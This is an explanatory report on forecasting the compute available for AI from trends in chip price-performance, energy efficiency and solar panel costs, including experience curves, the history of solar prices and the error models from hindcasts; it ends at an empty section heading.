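# Forecasting the compute available for AI from trends in hardware cost and energy

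## How cost, energy and hardware trends become a compute forecast

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. A compute forecast estimates how much of it they will have in a future year. Forecasters usually work out how fast a quantity with a long record has changed, then assume it will keep changing at that rate. The quantity might be the price of chips, the speed of the largest supercomputer or the cost of the solar panels that might power a data centre. They forecast compute because having more of it has reliably led to better models. The compute used for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI.

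### Operations and watts

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures speed, while training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run as of mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP.

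A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits (binary digits). Scientific simulations often need 64 bits, which give about 16 significant decimal digits. Neural networks can use much less precise numbers, and a chip can process short numbers faster than long ones. The H100, the NVIDIA chip that most AI developers relied on in 2023 and 2024, peaks at 67 trillion operations per second with 64-bit numbers, about 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers and about 1,980 trillion with 8-bit numbers. (NVIDIA advertises double the last two figures by assuming the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero.) The chip's peak speed therefore varies about 30-fold with the number format, so a figure in FLOP/s means little without the format. The usual format also changes over time. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that 16-bit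 training was well established, that 8-bit training was just emerging, and that 8 bits could plausibly become standard by about 2028.

To compare fleets of different chips, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses specified peak speed rather than measured performance, so two fleets with the same total can perform quite differently if one has slower memory or slower links between its chips.

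Watts and watt-hours are easily confused. A watt is a rate of energy use, one joule per second, and a watt-hour is the energy that one watt delivers in an hour. For example, a 40-watt bulb that burns for five hours uses 200 watt-hours (US Energy Information Administration, *Measuring electricity*). Data centres need megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (billions). A 100-megawatt site running at full load uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. The grid connection limits how many megawatts a site can draw, and the electricity bill depends mostly on how many megawatt-hours it uses.

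An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but a data center needs about twice that per chip. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses, for a total of roughly 1.4 kilowatts.

### Two routes to the same number

Two identities connect these units to a training run:

compute = hardware spending × price-performance × running time

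compute = power × energy efficiency × running time

In the first identity, dollars times FLOP/s per dollar gives a speed, and that speed times the number of seconds gives a total in FLOP. In the second, watts are joules per second, so multiplying them by operations per joule also gives a speed. Both are versions of the formula that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues use to estimate the compute used in past training runs: training time × number of chips × peak speed × utilisation. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%. The result of either identity has to be multiplied by utilisation to describe a real run.

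Some round numbers help. In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs. That works out at $50,000 and 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, with servers, networking and buildings included. (A forecaster who uses the price of the chips alone will overstate what a budget buys.)

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on 20,000 H100-equivalents. Their combined peak is 4×10^19 FLOP/s at 8 bits, or 4×10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. Over 100 days (8.6 million seconds), they could perform 3.5×10^26 operations at peak and about 1.4×10^26 at 40% utilisation.

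Now suppose that the local utility can supply only 20 megawatts. At 1.6 kilowatts for 2×10^15 FLOP/s, the hardware performs 1.25×10^12 operations per joule. Twenty megawatts therefore support 2.5×10^19 FLOP/s, which yields about 0.9×10^26 FLOP over the same hundred days at 40% utilisation. This is less than the budget allows, so power is the binding limit. The developer can run only 12,500 of its 20,000 H100-equivalents, leaving $375 million of equipment idle. With a 40-megawatt connection, the budget would be the limit instead. A forecast based only on money or only on electricity therefore gives an upper bound, and even the lower of the two results assumes that chip factories can fill the order.

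Because the factors multiply, their growth rates multiply too. Epoch AI split the growth of training compute for leading models since 2018 into faster chips (1.41× a year), more chips per run (1.69×) and longer runs (1.53×). Together these give about 3.6× a year. The same analysis measured 4.2× directly, and the figures differ because many models lack data on one factor or another.

To turn a compute trend into a power trend, Epoch AI rearranges the second identity, dividing growth in compute by growth in energy efficiency and growth in run length. With compute up 4.5× a year, efficiency up 1.4× and run length up 1.4×, power has to grow about 2.3× a year, close to the recorded 2.2×. If run length grew by only 15% a year, the same compute trend would need power to grow 2.8× a year. Longer runs have been an easy way to get more compute out of a given grid connection, but developers cannot lengthen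 them forever.

Better algorithms let a developer get the same capability from fewer operations. Neither identity covers this, but some forecasts add it as a further factor. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra as multiplying the price of compute, spending and algorithmic progress to get "effective" compute.

### Converting between growth rates

Sources state growth as an annual multiplier, a doubling time, or a number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. A quantity that multiplies by G each year doubles every ln 2 / ln G years and grows by log10 G orders of magnitude a year. The table applies these conversions to three rates that Epoch AI published in November 2026. The last column gives the number of years tenfold growth takes, which is one divided by the orders of magnitude per year.

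| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 1.4 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 | 2.5 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 | 5.8 years |

A percentage rise in performance per dollar corresponds to a smaller percentage fall in cost. If a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, the cost of a fixed amount of performance falls by 33% a year, since 1/1.49 is 0.67.

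Small differences in annual growth rates also compound quickly. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for growth in training compute is 4× to 6× a year. Over five years, compute would grow by a factor of about 1,000 at the low end and about 7,800 at the high end.

### Two rules for extending a trend

The time trend makes cost depend on the calendar alone:

cost(t) = cost(0) × exp(−mt)

Here t is the number of years from the start and m is the rate of decline. If m is 0.105, cost falls by 10% a year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, call this a generalised Moore's law. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on the most advanced chips had roughly doubled each year since 1959, and he expected this to continue for about a decade. Later writers extended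 the name to any steady exponential improvement, including in goods unrelated to computing.

The experience curve, or Wright's law, makes cost depend on how much of the product manufacturers have ever made:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

The constant a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by 2^(−b). *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines the learning rate as the percentage fall in cost per doubling, which is 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%, and ten doublings, a thousandfold increase in cumulative production, cut cost by 89%. Some analysts find a 26% learning rate for solar panels, which corresponds to a b of 0.43. Theodore Wright found the pattern in aircraft manufacture in 1936, and the usual explanation is that engineers learn by making things.

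The two rules often give the same forecast. If cumulative production grows exponentially, as exp(gt), then under the experience curve cost falls as exp(−bgt), which is a time trend with m = b × g. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) show in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that this equivalence also holds when the equations include random shocks. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found that production grew exponentially, at least roughly, for almost all of the 62 technologies they examined.

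The experience curve and the time trend give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. With a learning rate of 20% and cumulative production growing 30% a year, cost falls 8% a year. If growth in cumulative production then drops to 10% a year, the experience curve predicts that cost will fall only 3% a year, while the time trend still predicts 8%. The experience curve is therefore the natural choice for estimating how a building boom or a subsidy would affect prices. But it also requires a forecast of production, and it is valid only if production drives cost. Some of the causation surely runs the other way, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

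### The pull of the straight line

Anything that grows by a constant percentage a year plots as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, because each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor. An experience curve is also straight if both axes are logarithmic. Forecasters can extend such a line without a theory of chip design or solar manufacturing. Epoch AI recommends roughly this as a starting point, with past growth of 4–5× a year in training compute as the baseline before adjusting for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

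Extending the trend line on a logarithmic chart is a sensible default, but the chart makes it look safer than it is. If a centimetre of the axis stands for a factor of ten, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two misses by only three millimetres, yet that error is enormous for someone who has to build the power station. The slope can also depend heavily on which years the forecaster includes. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5× a year from 2024. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024 and then about doubled as buyers switched to a new generation of chips, so a line through those points averages over steps.

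A straight line may also combine several trends, some of which cannot last. Many training runs already take more than 100 days. If their length grew by 50% a year, runs would last a full year in a little over three years, and few developers would wait that long while rivals released new models. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, the speed of ordinary processors also departed from its trend, keeping pace with Moore's law until about 2005 and then falling behind. AI developers avoided the slowdown by moving to graphics processors, which perform many operations in parallel. A forecast made in 2010 by extending the trend in ordinary processors would have missed that shift.

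Farmer and Lafond partly address this by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's value is last year's value plus a constant and a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so the range of likely outcomes around the trend line widens with each year ahead.

### Whose compute?

Forecasts of "AI compute" can have quite different targets. One target is the compute of the largest single machine or site. In November 2026, Epoch AI identified SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A local grid connection matters more for this target than for any other.

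A forecast can also cover the world's total stock of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running, since chips take months to install. The stock depends on how many chips factories can make and how much the whole industry spends. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects a stock of 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. It multiplies growth in chip efficiency (1.35× a year) by growth in chip production (1.65× a year).

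The compute one developer can put into a single training run is the most relevant target for forecasting how capable future models will be, but it is also the hardest to observe. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Roughly half of its compute that year went to serving users and the other half to research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP, as large as Grok 4's, would occupy about 145,000 H100s, or under a tenth of OpenAI's fleet, for 100 days with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation.

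The size of the largest site also doesn't determine how much compute a developer can use. Developers rent much of their capacity, and Anthropic has rented all of xAI's first Colossus site. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses at once, so a training run can use more compute than any one building holds.

Over a longer period, the world's stock of AI compute limits how fast a single developer can grow. Epoch AI considers a case where two leading developers hold 20% of that stock and quadruple their capacity each year while the stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the stock, so a forecast that extended their earlier growth rate would overshoot by more each year.

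## The price of solar panels since 1976

The price of solar panels is the best-known example of an experience curve. A panel, or module, holds silicon cells that turn sunlight into electricity. Manufacturers price panels per watt-peak, which is one watt of output under standard full sunlight. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) estimates that a watt-peak cost about $29 to make in 1980, in 2015 dollars. At the end of 2025, a watt-peak sold for 9 cents.

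### The industry's curve

The 9-cent figure comes from the seventeenth edition of the *International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics (ITRPV)* (2026), an annual report by VDMA, a German engineering association. For every year since 1976, VDMA plots the average selling price at the end of the year, in 2025 dollars, against the total capacity of panels shipped up to then, with logarithmic scales on both axes. A straight line fitted to all the points gives a learning rate of 26%, meaning that the price fell by an average of 26% with each doubling of cumulative shipments.

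Manufacturers shipped 706 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels in 2025, barely more than the 703 GW of 2024. That brought the total shipped to date to 3,178 GW. Installers put up only 668 GW during the year. The rest replaced older panels, sat in warehouses or was still on its way to customers.

The price is an average for the spot market, where buyers pay the going rate for prompt delivery. It covers crystalline silicon panels, which make up about 98% of the market. *‘Wait-and-see’ approach driving stability in US module prices, according to Anza* (Casey, 2026) reports a median of 30 cents per watt in July 2026 for panels assembled in the United States. An estimate based on the 9-cent figure would therefore greatly underestimate the cost of an American solar farm.

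### How the dates change the slope

Estimates of the learning rate have risen gradually as the record has grown longer. Kavlak and colleagues cite studies from 2001 and 2006 that found about 20%. The roadmap's fifteenth edition gave 24.9% for 1976 to 2023, according to pv magazine USA's *ITRPV says solar module prices fell 50% in 2023*. The sixteenth edition gave 25.8% and the seventeenth gave 26%.

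The last of these increases occurred even though prices rose during 2025. The price after the rise, 9 cents, was still lower than the older line implied for 3.2 TW, and adding a point below the line at the far right of the chart makes the line steeper.

Choosing a later start year has a much bigger effect. Using only data from 2006 to 2025, VDMA gets a learning rate of 40.8%. Panels were unusually expensive in 2006 because silicon was scarce, and unusually cheap in 2025 because factories could make about twice as many as they shipped. Both conditions raise the estimated learning rate.

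A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. Cumulative shipments were 3.1 GW at the end of 2003 and have since grown about a thousandfold, or ten doublings. Suppose the underlying learning rate over those doublings was 26%, but the first price was double its trend value and the last price was half its trend value. A line drawn between those two prices would give a learning rate of 36%.

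Some of the steeper slope may reflect real changes in manufacturing, since mass production in China began around 2006 and factories became far larger. But the 40.8% rate also includes the effect of a swing from shortage to glut, so a forecaster who extends it is in effect assuming another such swing.

The learning rate also depends on which costs and which capacity are compared. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, by Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), estimates a learning rate of 34% for complete solar farms. Its regional rates range from 15% in Brazil to 49% in Europe. Europe's rate is probably so high because it already had a lot of solar capacity by 2010, so its capacity has doubled few times since, while production for the whole world made the panels it bought cheaper.

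The effect of these differences is small over one doubling but grows large over several. VDMA considers a scenario with 63.4 TW of panels installed by 2050, about 22 times the capacity at the end of 2025, which would take four and a half doublings. The table applies four of the published rates to a starting price of 9 cents per watt-peak.

| Learning rate | Basis | Price after one doubling | Price after 4.5 doublings |
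|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Studies from 2001 and 2006 | 7.2 cents | 3.3 cents |
| 24.9% | 1976–2023 | 6.8 cents | 2.5 cents |
| 26% | 1976–2025 | 6.7 cents | 2.3 cents |
| 40.8% | 2006–2025 | 5.3 cents | 0.9 cents |

A panel can't sell for the 2.3 cents per watt in the last column unless its maker uses much less silver or the metal gets cheaper. Manufacturers print silver onto cells to carry the current, and at June 2026 prices the silver alone cost about 2.5 cents per watt, according to PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026). In the roadmap's forecast, the most common type of cell will need 6.3 milligrams of silver per watt by 2036, down from about 10 in 2025, and copper is starting to replace silver in some other cells. Extending the trend line for decades means assuming many such substitutions.

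### The next doubling

At 706 GW a year, the next 3,178 GW will take four and a half years. If the learning rate stays at 26%, the price will fall from 9 cents to 6.7 cents by mid-2030, or by 6–7% a year on average. The yearly fall will shrink from 8% in 2026, when 706 GW adds 22% to cumulative shipments, to 5% in 2029, when the same output adds 13%.

Panels used to get cheaper about twice as fast. The ten doublings since 2003 took 2.2 years each, and a 26% fall in price per doubling works out at 13% a year. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that production costs fell by 9% a year from 1980 to 2001 and by 11% a year from 2001 to 2012.

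The choice between a time trend and an experience curve matters now that shipments have stopped growing. A time trend in which the price falls by 13% a year gives 4.8 cents by mid-2030, while the experience curve gives 6.7 cents if shipments stay flat. If shipments instead grew by 20% a year, cumulative shipments would next double in about three years, and on the experience curve the price would fall by 9% a year.

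The market may well shrink in 2026. The China Photovoltaic Industry Association has announced plans to cut panel production and installation, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. If worldwide shipments dropped by 15%, to 600 GW, the experience curve would still imply that prices fall 7% for the year, compared with 8% if shipments stayed flat. The curve never implies a price rise, because cumulative production can only go up. For 2025 it implied a fall of about 10%, but the price rose by about 9%, which is a normal error for a single year.

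### What made panels cheaper

None of this explains why the price fell. Kavlak and colleagues tackled that question with an engineering model of production cost, which they filled in with data for 1980, 2001 and 2012. In simplified form:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (watts per panel × yield)

The three costs in the numerator are per panel, and yield is the share of production that is usable. Factory costs cover labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment. The model assumes that a tenfold increase in factory size cuts these costs per panel by 46%.

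Dividing the fall in cost among its causes is difficult because so much changed at once. Between 1980 and 2001, the efficiency of panels (the share of the sunlight's energy that they convert) rose from 8% to 13%, which on its own cuts the cost per watt by 38%. But 38% of the original $29 is much more than 38% of a cost that other improvements have already reduced. The method therefore multiplies a type of average cost for the period, about $12, by the logarithm of the improvement. Since ln(13/8) is 0.49, the method attributes about $6 of the $25 fall to efficiency. Contributions calculated this way add up to the total fall.

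| Change | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon used | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers (the silicon slices that become cells) | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |
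| Total fall in cost per watt (2015 dollars) | $24.99 | $3.00 | $27.99 |

The right-hand column is a poor guide to what lowered costs recently, because $25 of the $28 fall came before 2001. An experience curve tracks proportional changes, which gives the later years much more weight. Cost fell by a factor of seven in the 21 years to 2001 and by a factor of almost four in the next 11. The largest single cause of the later decline was the growth of the typical factory over those 11 years, from 13 megawatts of panels a year to 1,000.

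Kavlak and colleagues then sort these changes by the activity behind them, attributing 59% of the total decline to research and development, 22% to economies of scale and only 7% to learning by doing, defined as small improvements that come from repeating routine work. Some of the sorting is a judgement call. For instance, they split the savings on other materials evenly between research and scale, and the share for learning by doing would be larger if routine work also helped to save silicon. Even so, learning by doing, the usual explanation of the experience curve, seems to account for only a small part of the decline.

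Market growth still mattered a lot, because it gave companies a reason to do research and build bigger factories. By the same paper's estimate, policies that expanded the market caused about 60% of the cost reduction, assuming companies did half of the research. But up to 23% of the reduction came from developments outside the solar industry, mostly in computer chips, and more solar production would not have caused those developments.

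Cumulative production keeps rising when annual sales are flat, but companies then have much less reason to expand. By the end of 2025 they had enough factories to make 1,460 GW of panels a year, about twice what they shipped. Dardour and colleagues report that investment in clean-technology factories more than halved between 2023 and the end of 2025. If scale and research, rather than cumulative production itself, made panels cheaper, the next doubling, 3 TW made in half-idle factories, may cut costs by less than earlier doublings did.

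Some of the past sources of improvement are also running out. Yield had already reached 95% by 2012. The most common panels now convert 23.5% of sunlight into electricity, and VDMA expects 26.3% within ten years for panels with a single light-absorbing layer, which would lower the cost per watt by only 11%. Tandem cells, which add a second layer of another material on top of the silicon, could be more efficient, and manufacturers expect to start mass-producing them around 2027.

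Estimates based on known improvements can understate how far costs will fall, though. In the 2018 paper, Kavlak and colleagues also worked out, as an illustration rather than a forecast, what would happen if most of the variables improved by 25%, yield reached 100% and factories grew tenfold. Cost would fall to 44% of its 2012 level, or about 48 cents per watt. By the end of 2025, panels sold for less than a fifth of that.

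### Price and production cost

The roadmap's curve tracks prices, while the engineering model deals with costs. The difference is the seller's margin, which widens in a shortage and can turn negative in a glut. Most of the large departures from the trend line come more from changes in margins than from changes in the technology.

The silicon shortage of the mid-2000s is the clearest case of a price rising more than production costs. Solar manufacturers had long relied on silicon that chip makers rejected. Around 2006 the solar industry's demand overtook the chip industry's, and the price of purified silicon surged. Panel makers paid more for their main material, but much of the increase was extra profit for silicon producers. Those producers then built more plants, and by 2012 silicon was cheaper than it had been in 2001.

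Panel prices halved in 2023, falling faster than the learning rate implies. Dardour and colleagues put the total fall from 2022 to 2024 at about two-thirds. Cumulative shipments roughly doubled over those two years, so a 26% learning rate accounts for a fall of only about a quarter. A two-thirds drop would normally take more than three and a half doublings. The main cause was a huge expansion of Chinese factories, whose owners competed so hard that they often sold panels close to or below the cost of making them.

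Companies cannot sell at a loss forever, and in 2025 and 2026 Chinese manufacturers and officials tried to end the price war. VDMA attributes the price rise of late 2025 mainly to a halt in factory construction in China. In April 2026 the Chinese government removed a tax rebate on exports of some solar products. Willis (2026) reports in *Tongwei, GCL Tech, Daqo among eight polysilicon leaders to sign fair pricing* that eight large producers of purified silicon agreed in August to curb sales below cost. Production costs also changed with the price of silver, which hit a record of $3,729 a kilogram in January and fell to $2,452 by June.

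These efforts did not produce a lasting recovery. Chinese manufacturers raised their asking prices in August as material costs rose, but export prices for standard panels at the end of September were still below their early-July level (Shanghai Metals Market, *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist*, 2026). European prices rose in October after two months of decline (Touriño Jacobo, *European solar module and inverter prices rose in October*, 2026). By November, Chinese export prices were slipping again while manufacturers cleared old stock ahead of a stricter efficiency standard (*China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock*, 2026).

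Forecasters would ideally fit their curves to production costs, but companies rarely publish them, and data from the early decades are scarce. Prices are a reasonable substitute over many doublings, because changes in the margin are small next to the overall decline, but they can be very misleading over one or two. If costs are still close to or above the 9-cent price, manufacturers could keep reducing them for years while the price hardly moves.

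### From panel price to electricity price

Data centres buy electricity rather than panels. The cost of solar electricity is usually measured by its levelised cost, which is the lifetime cost of a solar farm divided by the electricity it generates, with future amounts discounted. Dardour and colleagues calculate a global average of $44 per megawatt-hour for large solar farms completed in 2025. That is 89% less than in 2010 but 1% more than in 2024, a change they call flat. IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025) reports a 0.6% rise between 2023 and 2024. The levelised cost therefore stopped falling even though panels had just become far cheaper. Between 2022 and 2024, panel prices fell by two-thirds, while the levelised cost fell from $50 to $43.

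One reason is that panels are now a minor expense. The average solar farm completed in 2025 cost $667 per kilowatt to build. At the spot price, a kilowatt of panels cost $90, or 13% of that, although many developers paid more. The rest goes on inverters (which turn the panels' direct current into alternating current), mounting frames, cables, land, permits, labour and a grid connection. Across the countries that Dardour and colleagues surveyed, panels and inverters together accounted for about 35% of building costs. They used to matter much more. Improvements in the price and quality of panels and inverters produced about 60% of the past fall in building costs, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV and storage cost declines drive rapid fall in ‘firm LCOE’*.

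Financing is the other reason. A solar farm has no fuel bill, so its owner pays nearly everything up front and recovers the money over decades. An example shows how much the interest rate matters. The example farm costs $667 per kilowatt, lasts 25 years and needs $12 per kilowatt a year for upkeep. Its capacity factor is 16.5%, meaning its average output is 16.5% of its maximum, so each kilowatt of capacity produces 1,445 kilowatt-hours a year.

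- With money at 5% a year, the electricity costs $41 per megawatt-hour.
- With money at 8%, it costs $52.
- With money at 5% and free panels, it costs $37.

Free panels would lower the cost of solar electricity by about $4 per megawatt-hour, while a rise of three percentage points in the cost of capital would add more than $10. The next doubling of panel production would cut the price of panels by 2.3 cents per watt, saving a little over $1 per megawatt-hour.

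In 2025, the cost of building a solar farm fell by 6% worldwide, but the average capacity factor also fell, from 17.4% to 16.5%, which by itself raises the cost of electricity by about 5%. Financing became more expensive in China, where most of the new capacity was built. As a result, electricity from new Chinese farms cost 7% more than a year earlier, at $36 per megawatt-hour, even though the farms were 12% cheaper to build. American farms were 9% more expensive to build, mainly because of tariffs and supply problems, but cheaper financing brought the cost of their electricity down by 11%, to $62. The global average excluding China was $55.

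All these figures are for solar farms without batteries. These farms supply no power at night, so the figures understate the cost of running a data centre on solar power around the clock.

Dardour and colleagues expect building costs to keep falling, by 9% a year to $407 per kilowatt in 2030 and then by 3% a year to $351 in 2035. They describe these numbers as indicative and adjust them for labour, permitting and other regional costs. But the projection starts from their 34% learning rate, which they estimated from data that include the glut. If panel prices in 2023 and 2024 were low more because manufacturers sold at a loss than because production got cheaper, the 2030 figure is probably too low.

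## How well such extrapolations have predicted other technologies

Solar panels are a single technology, and forecasters discuss them often partly because their price kept falling. A fairer test covers many technologies, including ones that get little attention, and uses only what a forecaster could have known at the time. In such a test, called a hindcast, researchers fit a rule to the data up to some past year, forecast the years after it, and compare the forecasts with what happened. Three papers report hindcasts for between 51 and 62 technologies. The complexity scientist J. Doyne Farmer co-wrote all three and their datasets overlap heavily, so they are closer to one large test than to three independent ones.

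### The hindcasts

Nagy and colleagues collected cost and production records for 62 products, from transistors and aluminium to beer, each covering 10 to 39 consecutive years. They tested six rules for predicting cost, including the time trend and the experience curve. A third rule added a one-year lag to the experience curve. In a fourth, cost depended only on annual output, as it would if economies of scale explained everything. The other two combined the experience curve with annual output or with time. The team fitted each rule to all the data before a given year and measured the error as the logarithm of the ratio between predicted and actual cost.

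The experience curve did best, but it beat the time trend only slightly, and at long horizons the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The annual-output rule was clearly worse at short horizons. The rule that combined experience with time fitted past data well, but its extra parameter let it fit the noise in short records, and its forecasts were so erratic that the team dropped it from the ranking.

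For all five remaining rules, the square root of the error grew by about 0.025 a year, on top of a large initial error, so the error itself grows faster each year. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Electricity from large solar farms costs about two-thirds as much, which implies 4 cents in 2020 and 1.3 cents in 2030. New large farms averaged 5 cents in 2022 and 4.4 cents in 2025. The forecast for 2020 was roughly right, but the one for 2030 looks much too low. The outcome will probably still fall within the wide range.

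Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between products as between forecasting rules. The best forecasts were for products such as beer, sodium and cane sugar.

Farmer and Lafond tested only the time trend, but in more depth. From 66 technologies they kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made each forecast from six years of data (five yearly changes), then moved the window forward a year and forecast again, which produced 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years. Six years is very little data, but a short window leaves more years for testing. When they lengthened the window to 16 yearly changes, the errors shrank about as much as their theory predicted. They found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast, though few records are long enough to test this.

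Lafond and colleagues then compared the time trend with the experience curve on 51 of these technologies, using the same short window. The two rules usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. The experience curve was slightly more accurate, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. However, the researchers gave it the true production figures for the years ahead, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. A forecaster who had to predict production as well could easily lose that small advantage.

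### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond's main contribution is a formula for how wrong a forecast is likely to be. It starts from the random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of cost, then

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. A forecaster who fits a line through all the past data expects the price to return to that line after an expensive year. In a random walk the shock is permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest price.

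To forecast h years ahead, the forecaster adds h times the estimated drift to today's value of y. The estimated drift is the average of the last m yearly changes. The intermediate values cancel in this average, so it equals the last value minus the first, divided by m.

The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- **Future shocks.** Each of the next h years brings a shock with variance K². If the shocks are independent, their variances add up to K² × h.
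- **A wrong drift.** The average of m shocks has variance K²/m. The forecaster multiplies the drift by h, which multiplies the variance of this error by h², giving K² × h²/m.

Together these give

forecast variance = K² × (h + h²/m)

Future shocks contribute more to the forecast error until the horizon is as long as the record, and error in the estimated drift contributes more after that. With a record of only five yearly changes, the switch comes after five years. A short record also gives a poor estimate of K, so Farmer and Lafond multiply the expected squared error by (m−1)/(m−3) and replace the normal distribution with Student's t, which assigns a higher probability to large misses.

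In the hindcasts, the squared errors grew with the horizon much as this formula predicts, but were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond explain the difference by autocorrelation, the tendency of a good or bad year to be followed by another like it. Some of this autocorrelation may be an artefact, since annual average prices spread a sudden change over two years. In their extended model, a fraction θ of each shock repeats in the following year. They estimate θ at 0.63, so a shock that raises log cost by 0.10 one year raises it by another 0.063 the next.

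This barely affects a one-year forecast but matters a lot over ten years. Each shock eventually has 1.63 times its initial effect, so it adds 2.66 (1.63²) times its own variance to the long-run variance. The variance of the yearly changes is only 1.40 (1 + 0.63²) times that of a shock. A forecaster who looks only at those changes therefore underestimates the long-run variance by a factor of 1.9, which accounts for the missing factor of two.

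The value of θ is the least secure part of the model. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it reproduced the errors they had observed, whereas the estimates for individual technologies averaged only about 0.25. This one value fits the errors at 20 different horizons, which is encouraging but isn't independent confirmation.

### A ten-year forecast for solar panels

Farmer and Lafond's solar data end in 2013, when panels cost 82 cents per watt-peak. From 33 yearly changes in log cost, they estimated an average change (drift) of −0.10 per year and a standard deviation (K) of 0.15. The median forecast for 2023 is therefore 82 × e^(−1), or 30 cents.

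The simple formula gives a variance of 0.15² × (10 + 100/33), or 0.29, and a standard deviation of 0.54. Autocorrelation raises the variance to 0.53 and the standard deviation to 0.73. About 95% of outcomes should lie within two standard deviations of the median. Since e^(2 × 0.73) is 4.3, the range runs from the median divided by 4.3 to the median multiplied by 4.3, or from 7 cents to $1.29, an 18-fold spread.

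The table repeats the calculation for other horizons. The last two columns give the factor by which to multiply and divide the median to get the 95% range.

| Years ahead | Median price per watt-peak (2013 dollars) | Factor without autocorrelation | Factor with autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | $0.50 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 | $0.30 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 20 | $0.11 | 5.5 | 10 |

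For 2025, the same method gives a median of 25 cents and a range from 5 cents to $1.27. The actual price at the end of that year was 9 cents, or roughly 7 cents in 2013 dollars. This was inside the range, but the median was more than three times too high. The comparison is rough because the two price series aren't identical.

Computer hardware improves faster than solar panels, but its costs are also more volatile. Across the 53 technologies, those with a faster decline generally had higher volatility (K). For transistors, the drift was −0.50 and K was 0.24, estimated from 37 yearly changes. These values give a median forecast that transistors will become about 150 times cheaper in ten years, with a 95% range from 15 to 1,500 times. The cost is therefore very likely to keep falling, but the size of the decline is very uncertain.

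Records for AI hardware are also short. Epoch AI's growth rates for training compute, for instance, use data from 2018 or 2020 onwards. If the solar record had had only eight yearly changes instead of 33, the ten-year factor would have been 6.6 instead of 4.3, even before allowing for the poorer estimate of K. A forecast that multiplies several such trends also combines their errors.

### Why the rules are hard to tell apart

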